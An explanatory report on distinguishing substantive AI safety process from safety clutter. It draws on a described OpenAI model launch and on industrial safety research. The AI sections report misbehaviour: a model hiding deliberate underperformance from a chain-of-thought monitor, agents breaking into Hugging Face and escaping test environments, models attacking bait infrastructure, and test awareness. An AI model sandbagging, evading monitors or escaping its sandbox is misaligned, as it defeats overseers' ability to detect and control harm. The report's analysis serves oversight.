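# How to Tell Substantive Safety Process from Safety Clutter at AI Developers

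## What AI developers' safety process consists of

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models may help people build biological weapons or break into computer systems, and may also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The companies therefore run a safety process alongside ordinary development, consisting of tests, rules for acting on the results, protective measures, committees and published reports. Most of them publish the rules in a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

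Outsiders such as regulators, customers and journalists know this process mainly through what developers write about it. They have to judge from those documents whether the process makes harm less likely or mostly displays concern about harm.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after putting it through each part of its process and describing much of that in public.

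OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model at the "High" level adds significantly to an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. By "severe harm", OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

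To place a model on this scale, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each automated test has a cutoff score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. One biology test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set the cutoff at 31%, about the 80th percentile among virologists who took the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 55.78%. On another test, with 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and a cutoff of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal to answer counts as a success. OpenAI used the higher figure, found that Astra had passed the cutoff on three of its four tests for the High level, and treated the model as High in biology. It also suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative.

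The strongest evidence in cybersecurity came from a test in which experts had Astra attack a widely used, hardened web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. OpenAI had announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so.

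Because of that conclusion, OpenAI needed safeguards, which are measures that change what a model will do, what it can reach or who can use it. OpenAI trained Astra to stick to its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also moved work on Astra into more isolated computing environments and opened the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

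A review body then examines the case for release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders from several departments. Under the framework, the group receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report lists the ways severe harm could occur and describes how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees this process.

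OpenAI publishes a system card with the model, reporting its evaluations, risks and safeguards. Astra's card includes some unwelcome findings. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor that read only this text caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the card only summarizes the safeguards report that the Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on. OpenAI keeps the full report internal.

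After release, an automated system reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works for customers, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that the system may miss misbehaviour or catch it only after the harmful act. By the end of September, OpenAI had also updated the card to correct a set of health scores from a misconfigured test and to caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable.

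### Two views of why the process grows

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. OpenAI (2026) added a second in May, written to match Californian and European rules. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Its long-term aim is for developers to produce safety cases, as the aviation and nuclear power industries already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

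This growth may be how a large company keeps acting on its good intentions. In a small laboratory, someone worried about a test result can talk directly to the person who decides on the launch. In a company with thousands of employees and frequent releases, those two people may never meet, so the check happens only if a rule names who must make it and who must read the result. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its framework, saying that stronger models will need planning across the whole company that goes well beyond measuring what they can do. Written thresholds also make a bad result harder to explain away. For example, OpenAI published its definition of a Critical cyber model more than a year before testing Astra against it.

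A more suspicious view is that the process absorbs effort and criticism without reducing risk. On this view, engineers spend the week documenting a safeguard when they could be attacking it. A critic who asks whether the model is safe receives a very long report and has to spend a month finding out what is missing. Managers may release a model that would have worried them if it hadn't passed through a review. METR's count gives this view a little support. All twelve policies had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy itself, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. Some of the more demanding commitments are therefore less common. However, METR was comparing wording, and omitting a clause makes little difference if a company's models are far from dangerous.

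The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the process, and Astra's history is ambiguous on that point. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that summer's tighter controls to both the break-in and the early signs that Astra might be Critical. People who credit the framework can point to its threshold, while those who think it had no effect can argue that any company would have tightened its controls after a break-in.

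### Three things an outsider may be looking at

Part of a developer's safety process may reduce risk, it may be sincerely meant to reduce risk but fail to, or the developer may keep it for appearance. The last two are both safety clutter, meaning activity in the name of safety that does not make operations safer.

OpenAI's monitoring before August 2026 is a fair example of a sincere process that fell short. The company focused it on the training runs and internal uses that it judged most dangerous, and later acknowledged that the monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI's old risk ratings are harder to classify. Earlier versions of its framework included "low" and "medium" levels, and the company publicly rated its o1-preview model "medium" for biological threats. In 2025 it dropped both levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in the work.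 So outsiders had been reading a rating that wasn't used in the process it seemed to describe. OpenAI may have kept the levels because somebody liked how a four-step scale looked, but it is at least as likely that nobody had got round to removing them.

Outsiders struggle to tell these processes apart, partly because of secrecy. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of the safeguards would help attackers, but redactions also make it hard to tell a thorough report from a thin one. Outside testers see more, but their work has limits too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring. It did not have time to complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company began a pilot in November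 2026 in which METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards on site.

There are also few accidents to count. The catastrophes OpenAI wrote its framework for have not happened, and a year without one could result from a good process, from a poor process and good luck, or from a model that was never dangerous enough to cause one. Smaller incidents are more common. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared alongside news that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases of AI agents escaping their test environments. That number is hard to interpret, because a company that watches its models more closely will find more escapes.

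Finally, every developer gains from looking safe, whether or not it is, because a reputation for care helps with customers, regulators and recruits. The developer also picks most of the tests and writes up the results. Press coverage may not add an independent check. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but its source was an OpenAI blog post about the company's own retrospective tests.

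### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a safety process comes in four kinds, from weakest to strongest: documents, decisions, physical or technical changes, and outcomes. Evidence is stronger when it is harder to produce without reducing any risk.

Documents are the easiest part of a safety process to produce. They record what someone intended, or wanted others to believe, at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described a revision as future work. By then it had paused some of its training, but readers couldn't have learned that from the framework.

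A decision is better evidence when the developer gives something up by making it. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions while conceding that the restrictions would get in the way of legitimate defensive work, which makes the product less useful to paying customers. Decisions can have other motives, though. A company may hold a product back because it is unfinished and later give safety as the reason.

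Technical changes tend to last after attention has moved elsewhere, and other people can test them. The monitoring that OpenAI extended in August uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run. A company probably wouldn't spend that much just to have something to report, though it could still be spending the money on the wrong danger.

The most direct evidence that a safety process works is that harm, or behaviour that leads to harm, becomes rarer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running and added security infrastructure as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This is a large difference in the behaviour that had led to the break-in. However, OpenAI designed and ran the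 test itself, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such awareness in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders learn about nearly everything, including decisions and technical changes, through documents. A blog post about a pause in training is only a claim that the developer decided to pause. Such a claim is more credible if someone other than the developer could contradict it. For example, any customer can check whether Astra refuses a request, but nobody outside OpenAI could watch a training run stop.

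### Indicators

An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely if a safety process is substantive than if it is clutter, or the reverse. Its strength depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 in every 100 developers with a substantive safety process would publish a test in which their own safeguard failed, and that 20 in every 100 developers whose process is clutter would do the same. A substantive developer is then three times as likely to publish such a test. An undecided observer, who gives each possibility a 50% chance, can picture 100 developers of each kind. Of the 80 that publish, 60 are substantive, so the observer should be 75% confident that a developer that publishes one is substantive. An observer who started at 20% should rise to about 43%. If the developer publishes no such test, the undecided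 observer should drop to 33%, because 40 substantive developers and 80 of the others publish none.

Publishing a safety framework, however impressive the document, is very weak evidence of a substantive safety process if almost every developer publishes one. Suppose 95% of developers with a substantive process have published a framework, and 90% of the rest have too. An observer who thought a developer was 50% likely to have a substantive process would raise that estimate only to about 51% on learning that it had published one.

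Nobody has the true figures for AI developers, so the arithmetic is mainly useful as a reminder to consider how often each sign would appear if the process were clutter. Signs from the same source, such as two claims in one blog post, do not count twice. Developers can also learn which signs outsiders look for and start producing them, which moves the ratio back towards one.

A sign can also expose safety work done only for show without helping to detect sincere work that fails. Honest companies may publish their failed tests equally often whether or not their monitors work, so an outsider has to know how the safeguards perform to tell these companies apart.

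## Safety work and the safety of work

Construction, energy and other hazardous industries had safety departments long before AI developers did, and researchers have tried to find out how much of those departments' work prevents harm. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as activities inside an organisation whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and safety meetings. They define the safety of work as the actual prevention of injury. A company can do a lot of safety work without making anyone less likely to get hurt.

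Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. The performance can be sincere. Managers have to convince regulators, clients and themselves that they are doing enough, because the company could not stay in business otherwise. They can't easily show that the work itself is safe, since a year without serious injuries may just be luck, so they rely on evidence of safety work instead, such as a completed audit.

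Provan and Rae (2020) told Australian workplace inspectors in a talk, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, that safety depends directly on the surroundings and equipment, the people nearby, how workers do the task, and their tools. Any other safety activity has to work through one of these. For example, an induction for new workers prevents an injury only if it changes what someone knows, that person then acts differently on site, and the different action avoids a hazard. Provan and Rae accept that this happens, but they complain that people can rarely point to a particular risk assessment or meeting and say what it changed.

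Each extra step between a safety measure and the hazard is another chance for the effect to disappear. A guard bolted over a moving blade protects a worker even if he hasn't read the procedure. A written procedure has to be read, remembered and followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he reads it half the time, remembers it when he needs it in half of those cases, and then follows it in half of those. The procedure then affects his behaviour one time in eight, and even that helps only if whoever wrote it was right about the hazard.

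### Four kinds of safety work

Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, which *smoke screen safety*, a critical post on the website SafetyRisk, lists with short definitions.

Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety and achieves it. A common example is the "safety moment", a few minutes at the start of a meeting in which someone talks about safety. In a podcast episode listed in *Explore every episode of The Safety of Work*, Rae and Provan describe the aim as letting the organisation believe "it is a champion of safety". They know of nobody who seriously thinks a safety moment makes people safer. In their view, it gives people five minutes to put safety first before they have to trade it against other things in the same meeting. Social safety work might still prevent harm indirectly. For example, an engineer who believes her managers mean what they say about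 safety may report a crack she would otherwise have kept quiet about, and someone may repair it.

Demonstrated safety work is meant to show outsiders that a job is safe. A contractor may write a method statement, which sets out how to do a job safely, because the client or an inspector will ask for it. This can prevent harm if the outsider spots a gap and the contractor closes it, or if the contractor fixes a problem beforehand because an inspection is coming. Neither happens if the inspector only checks that the document exists.

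Administrative safety work means establishing and following rules and requirements. A rule prevents harm when it leads the person doing the job to act more safely. Much administrative work affects that person even less directly, because it consists of collecting data and maintaining documents for the management system that contains the rules.

Physical safety work changes the work environment, as when a crew shores up the walls of a trench. It prevents harm fairly directly, although someone still has to pick the right hazard and maintain the equipment.

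One activity can be several kinds of safety work. Before starting a task, workers in some industries do a "Take 5", a brief check for hazards. They may do the check to avoid getting hurt, but they write it down so they can later show they did it.

### How safety professionals spent their time

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied what safety professionals do at work. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior professionals every month for six months, and a researcher embedded with them spent more than 240 hours observing. The researchers asked what each task was meant to achieve, then sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

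The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and often could not say what their work was meant to achieve. The researchers found no work aimed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals also made little use of safety research, and their advice came second to the objectives of line managers, who run the operations. In the Safety Labs by Slice interview *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional*, Provan called the lack of risk reduction "scary". He had been looking for people who did a task because the business had a particular problem and the task would make frontline staff safer.

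Physical safety work was hard for these professionals partly because they had little authority over what needed to change. Provan says that safety staff can usually decide what safety training people need and how to classify an incident, and may sign off a project at certain stages, but rarely have a say in how to design a site or how many people work a shift. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026) collects other research that fits this account. Managers ask safety staff about technical details but seldom consult them before buying machinery, and others have often made the expensive choices before safety staff get involved. An Australian survey, now two decades old, found that safety staff spent much more time on solutions such as protective equipment and procedures than on the design and planning of work.

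Useful work can also be invisible to the people who judge it. One senior professional told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was about 20 conversations a week, which carried information between departments and caught problems early. The company could not see these conversations, but it got upset when a report was a day late.

Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) argue in *Safety II professionals* that safety staff also have to close tasks faster than they open them. An inspection that raises new questions creates more work, and outsiders may see every open item as a failing, so safety staff have a reason to prefer checks with simple answers and a clear end.

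The study included only twelve people, and the researchers began with categories that two of them had devised, so the results depend partly on whether those categories fit. The study followed safety professionals, but engineers and supervisors do much of the work of choosing equipment and setting up a job, so a company could do plenty of physical safety work outside its safety department. Similarly, someone who counts an AI developer's safety staff, or the reports they write, could miss an infrastructure engineer who cuts a test environment off from the internet.

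### Probative blindness

The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for cases where an activity raises confidence in safety even though it could not have revealed a problem. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something. In their 2020 paper, Provan and colleagues list the same failing among the hazards of hazard analysis and describe it as unjustified comfort that a system is safer than it is.

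Provan gave the inspectors a fitting example, though he was making a different point. The apprentice sits in the truck and fills out the Take 5 form while the rest of the crew sets up the job, and then everyone initials it. The apprentice isn't looking at the site, so the form would be the same whatever was wrong there, yet a manager who reads it may feel reassured.

Audits can have this weakness on a much larger scale. The Moura coal mine in Queensland had passed a series of audits before its disaster in the 1990s. Provan recounts that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded that any experienced person who walked on site with a blank sheet of paper and talked to a few people would have known within half a day what needed doing. The auditors may have been honest but checked things that had little to do with the danger.

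Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and orders a test that never gives a false alarm. If the test would find the flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result should lower the manager's estimate to about 2%. If it would find the flaw only one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 18%. If the test cannot find the flaw at all, the estimate should stay at 20%, no matter how long the report is.

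OpenAI has published a detection rate for at least one of its own checks, a chain-of-thought monitor that caught fewer than 11% of cases when testers told Astra to underperform in secret. If Astra would hide its abilities in the same way without instructions, a lack of alerts from that monitor is hardly any reassurance. Without this test, readers could have mistaken the lack of alerts for evidence of good behaviour. Coverage also matters, because a monitor cannot detect anything in a training run it isn't connected to.

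A review body can miss hazards in the same way. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a report that leaves out a route to harm, its approval provides no evidence about that route. A developer can test how much a committee notices by giving it a report with a known error and seeing whether anyone objects.

### One model launch, sorted into the four kinds

Rae and Provan did not write about AI developers. The table below applies their definitions to ten activities around the launch of Astra. The sorting is this report's, not theirs or OpenAI's. OpenAI has described nine of the activities in public. The tenth, the message to staff, is an assumed example, because outsiders seldom see the social safety work inside a company. "Physical" here covers safeguards.

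| Activity | Main kind | What would have to happen for it to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders tell staff that safety matters more than the launch date (assumed) | Social | An employee reports a fault that they would have kept to themselves, and someone fixes it. |
| OpenAI publishes the system card | Demonstrated | Customers read about a weakness and keep Astra away from tasks where it matters, or staff fix a weakness because they would otherwise have to publish it. |
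| The UK's AI Security Institute tests how easily Astra can evade monitoring | Demonstrated | The testers find a gap that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI closes it. |
| Staff run biology and cybersecurity evaluations | Administrative | A high score leads to safeguards that OpenAI would not otherwise have put in place. |
| Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Administrative | While writing, someone notices a route to harm that no safeguard covers, and engineers build one. |
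| The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports | Administrative | The group asks for a change that staff had not planned, and OpenAI's leadership accepts it. |
| Engineers train Astra to stick to its refusals | Physical | People planning attacks fail to get round the refusals and cannot get equally good help elsewhere. |
| Engineers move work on Astra into more isolated computing environments | Physical | The isolation holds when a model tries to get out. |
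| OpenAI opens the most advanced cyber functions to a small group first | Physical | Attackers do not get into the group or take over a member's account. |
| An automated system watches Astra while it works for customers | Physical | The system recognises a harmful act early enough to stop it. |

Some of these placements are debatable. The UK institute's tests count as demonstrated work because they give OpenAI something to show outsiders, but the testers may also find real faults. The system card comes out with the model, so it can affect the launch only if staff act earlier, knowing what they will have to publish.

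Evaluations fit the scheme worst. Anyone can see whether a trench has shoring, but nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it can break into a hardened browser or whether its refusals will hold. Safeguards at an AI developer therefore depend on testing much more than shoring does. The browser test is administrative work that reduces risk fairly directly, because its result helped to place Astra at the level where OpenAI's framework requires the earliest safeguards. Rerunning the two biology tests that OpenAI suspected were too easy does not reduce risk if every new model passes them and OpenAI would apply the same safeguards anyway.

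Physical work isn't automatically effective either. After refusal training, Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the trick prompts about cyberattacks, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

### Objections to the model

Rules and records can reduce risk even though they are far from the hazard, because they preserve lessons after the people who learned them have left. Provan told the inspectors that he did not want to make it optional to wear a harness five metres up, test the air in a dangerous confined space, or shore a three-metre-deep excavation. Industries learned many of these precautions from accidents.

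Records also help people coordinate, although a small group may manage without them. In WorkSafe Queensland's *safety clutter and what to do about it*, a safety professional recalls an excavation crew who told him he wouldn't see any safety on their site. They had just come across a large rock, stopped work, talked it over, brought up the machine and planned how to deal with it. He thought they had managed safety exceptionally well. Everyone in that crew could see the rock, but at a large AI developer, a written report may be the only way a finding reaches the people who need it.

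The case for demonstrated work depends on trust. Rae and Provan accept that organisations may need safety work that prevents no injuries, because stakeholders would otherwise stop them from operating. This benefits the company, but it benefits the public only if the work also helps outsiders tell a safe company from an unsafe one.

Demonstrating safety also takes time from other work. Provan and Rae have seen supervisors go from spending the whole day with their crews to spending half of it on paperwork for the next day, much of it about safety. They call this a zero-sum game, which seems too strong for a company that can hire more people to write reports, but is more plausible where the person writing the report is one of the few who could fix the problem. The researchers also describe harm to workplace culture, as workers who fill in many forms that only protect their managers stop believing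 anyone who tells them that a particular precaution matters.

*smoke screen safety* raises the more basic objection that none of the four kinds is what safety is about. On this view, safety means helping people tackle risk while respecting them as persons, and the model has no place for ethics or for helping. Provan's own interviews lend this some support. The 20 weekly conversations that one professional valued most did not directly affirm, prove, regulate or rebuild anything. An AI researcher who helps a colleague make sense of a strange log entry is doing something similar. But the post goes too far in dismissing physical safety too, because shoring protects the worker in a trench regardless of how anyone has engaged with him.

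There is also little evidence about which safety work helps. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, point out that almost every safety-critical industry uses safety cases or something equivalent, but hardly anyone has investigated whether they make systems safer. This complicates OpenAI's aim of having AI developers produce them too. The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Rae and Provan are fairly sure that much safety work has some effect, but they don't know which parts do.

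Rae and colleagues recommend measuring the steps by which a safety activity is supposed to work, because accidents are usually too rare to show its overall effect. If a manager's behaviour is meant to improve safety by teaching workers something, a researcher can observe the behaviour and test what the workers know. At an AI developer, the equivalent is to check whether a test result reached the people deciding on release, whether they asked for a change, whether engineers made it, and whether the changed safeguard then stopped attacks. For Astra, OpenAI has published test scores and some results for the finished safeguards, but outsiders can see much less of the steps in between.

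## Safety clutter in industry and the tests for it

Rae and Provan coined the term "safety clutter" in a 2018 study with Weber and Dekker. The term covers accumulated procedures, documents, roles and activities. Whether any of these is clutter depends on what it achieves in a particular workplace, so nobody can tell just by reading a form.

In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) group the study with bottom-up research that consulted frontline workers or looked inside single organisations. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) point out that the study explained how clutter arises across whole systems and was not meant to provide a tool for daily decisions. The study does offer three tests that a company can apply to any safety activity, and it traces clutter to three mechanisms.

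### Duplication, generalisation and over-specification

Duplication means doing two things that serve the same purpose. One company had its drivers fill in a form before each trip with their route and planned breaks, and a manager signed it. A couple of years later, it fitted its vehicles with equipment that let an operations centre track them around the clock, but drivers kept filling in the form. In his WorkSafe Queensland talk, Provan recalls that when he asked why, staff said they needed to know where people were going, then thought about it and agreed that they probably didn't need the form any more.

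Protective measures can be an exception to Rae's claim, in the notes to The Safety of Work's podcast episode about the study, *What is safety clutter?*, that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. Any one measure can fail, so a second can be useful. Suppose two monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, so the second monitor is well worth having. But if both read the same text, and a model has learned to keep signs of an attack out of it, the second may add nothing.

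Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense. Provan describes companies that required permits for high-risk jobs, believed this worked, and extended the requirement to every job. Workers then had five or ten times as many permits to fill in. They learned to fill them in quickly and stopped treating the fifth of their jobs that were dangerous differently from the rest, so extending the rule made it less effective for high-risk jobs.

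Over-specification means describing a simple precaution in too much detail. Provan found a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product sold in supermarkets.

### Contribution, confidence and consensus

For the contribution test, a company asks which risk an activity should reduce, and how. For the confidence test, it asks what evidence shows that the activity reduces that risk in its own workplace. For the consensus test, it asks whether the people involved, including managers, technical specialists and the workers the activity should protect, agree that it helps.

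Provan thinks companies have usually considered only contribution, and have assumed it rather than checked it. At one mining site, staff praised their Take 5 process, a brief hazard check before each task. He asked how they knew it was working, and they answered that people were filling in the cards. They then went through every card from one month, about 8,000 in all, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. By the third day nobody had repaired it, but the job could not wait, so the worker did it anyway and went back to ticking boxes.

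The tests can also show that an activity that looks useless is useful. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea told Provan that their hazard cards were obvious clutter, because headquarters required them in English and the workers didn't speak English. When he looked at how the cards were filled in, he found supervisors meeting with ten or twelve workers at a time, asking each what they thought about the job and writing down the answers. He calls it the best conversation of its kind he had seen in 20 years.

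Even safety staff often lack consensus on which activities reduce risk. Provan asked a safety team of about 150 people to rate some 25 of their company's activities, from audits to safety alerts, by how much each reduced risk where the work happens. More than half of the activities scored neutral. The team may have been divided or may not have known, but either way it did not affirm that much of its own work reduced risk.

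### Why clutter builds up

Every audit, meeting and accident investigation is an occasion to add a safety activity, but hardly anything prompts people to remove one. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then a researcher in the same group at Griffith University, explains in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that the organisations the group studied added activities without asking for evidence but demanded strong evidence before removing one. He calls the result a "ratchet effect".

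Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company adopts 100 safety activities without asking for evidence that they work, and half of them do. Staff can remove an activity only by proving that it is useless, and they manage this for one in ten of the useless ones. The company ends up with 50 activities that work and 45 that don't, even if everyone acted in good faith.

Asking to remove a form also carries a personal risk, because an employee who says it doesn't help can seem not to care about safety. When Provan's group asks people what stops them removing an activity they know is ineffective, about two thirds name legal liability, and the other third worry about removing something that protects workers.

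Provan believes the legal fear is mostly misplaced, because a prosecutor can use a company's failure to follow its own rules against it. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard reports a similar view among people in the construction industry, who said that defensive paperwork gives largely illusory protection. Companies also impose about two thirds of their requirements on themselves, according to a 2014 report by the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics that Provan cites.

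Shire is especially wary of measures that companies adopt soon after an accident, when everyone feels pressure to act. He says that something going wrong is not evidence that anything needs to be done. This seems too strong, because an accident can reveal an unknown hazard, though it doesn't show that a proposed remedy will work.

### Clutter on building sites

Lim, Lingard and colleagues at RMIT University wanted to know whether people with conflicting interests would recognise the same clutter. They interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, half from contractors and the rest from clients, regulators, unions, an employer association and a consultancy. All these groups saw clutter as a problem, and the researchers sorted the clutter interviewees described into misintended, excessive and irrelevant practices.

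Misintended practices add nothing to safety and survive as box-ticking or as proof of compliance. Excessive practices are useful at their core, but people have added too much to them. A union representative complained of 32-page method statements, when he could barely remember what he had read after four or five pages. An employer representative said that statements had become so bloated that nobody read them, so companies added a card for workers to check the same hazards again. Irrelevant practices do not fit the work, often because conditions changed or nobody consulted the workers.

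The interviews also show how outside demands add to the build-up of safety paperwork. One contractor had nine audits in 20 days and ended up with 20-page documents after dealing with five builders who each wanted their own additions. A consultant described staff adding to a document after every incident or near miss until it ran to 20, 30 or 50 pages: "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing". Another contractor spent perhaps 70% of some weeks on administration and only 30% looking at the site.

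According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, Raheemy and colleagues, a team led from the University of Colorado that included Lingard, held focus groups with 29 safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites. They made the idea of clutter more precise by treating it as waste inside an activity, not as the whole activity. When one crew sat through the same hazard information in three meetings on one day, the repetition was clutter, though a briefing before a job is not clutter in itself.

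They call this "conditional" clutter, because a better design could fix it. It includes useful information that people cannot find among everything else. A very long system card could have the same fault. "Pure" clutter has little value however well people carry it out. Their examples include outdated policies that companies keep from habit, and using a company's total recordable injury rate to judge its risk of serious injuries.

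This distinction makes it easier to fix an activity without abolishing it, but it still relies on researchers and practitioners to judge what is wasteful. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

### One surgical checklist, two results

Surgery offers better data on whether a safety document works, because hospitals perform enough operations for researchers to count the harm directly. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, meant to improve communication and make care more consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania.

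The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reported that, among more than 7,600 patients, the complication rate fell from 11% to 7% with the checklist, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use checklists, so researchers could study the results outside a trial. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rate before the checklist as 0.71%, and the researchers found no significant change afterwards.

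About 386 in every 10,000 Ontario operations had complications before the checklist, and 382 after it. If complications had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the second figure would have been about 246. The Ontario study's margin of error runs from a 10% reduction in the odds of a complication to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have helped a little, but a reduction as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

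One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the hospitals' own reports of full compliance. If he was right, the checklist was much like the 8,000 Take 5 cards. However, Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the eight hospitals didn't follow every item either, yet they improved, so incomplete use cannot be the whole explanation.

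The checklist may also have worked in the eight hospitals because staff there took part in a programme to improve teamwork. The change in culture may have helped more than the list. In Ontario, many hospitals adopted a checklist because of a policy, and some may have changed little else.

Ontario may have had less harm to prevent, since its complication rate started at about a third of the other hospitals' rate. Part of that gap could be undercounting, because the Ontario study used administrative records, which can miss complications. Both studies also compared outcomes before and after adoption, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have made the checklist look more effective than it was. Three months may have been too short for Ontario's teams to get used to the checklist.

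The two studies cannot settle which explanation matters most, but they show why the confidence test requires evidence from the workplace in question. The checklist had a plausible contribution in both places and excellent results elsewhere, yet there was no clear benefit in Ontario. An AI developer that copies another company's safety framework word for word cannot assume it will get the same results.

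### Applying the tests to an AI developer

Rae, Provan and their colleagues wrote the three tests for managers, who can walk around a site and ask questions. Outsiders have much less access to an AI developer. The table below applies the tests, with adapted questions, to a review body's examination of a safeguards report before a launch.

| Test | Question about the review | Can an outsider answer it? |
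|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Which mistakes could the reviewers catch that the staff who wrote the report would miss, and what can they make staff change? | Partly. A published framework may state the reviewers' powers, but seldom what they look for. |
| Confidence | How often have the reviewers asked for a change, and did the changed safeguard then stop attacks that had worked before? Would they notice a known error that someone had planted in the report? | Rarely, unless the developer publishes these results or lets someone independent check them. |
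| Consensus | Do the engineers who write the report, the reviewers and the leaders who receive it all think the review improves the decision? | Hardly ever. Outside assessors working on site could ask, and former staff sometimes talk. |

The answers differ for procedures that affect the product directly. Customers can apply the confidence test to refusal training without the developer's help, but they can barely apply it to a committee.

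Outsiders can spot possible duplication from documents alone, as with OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks, but they can't tell whether staff do the work twice or do it once and write it up twice. Generalisation is harder to see. If a developer ran its full set of biology tests on every minor update, the published results would look thorough, and perhaps only insiders would know that the tests had taken up a week that staff were supposed to spend examining a much more capable model.

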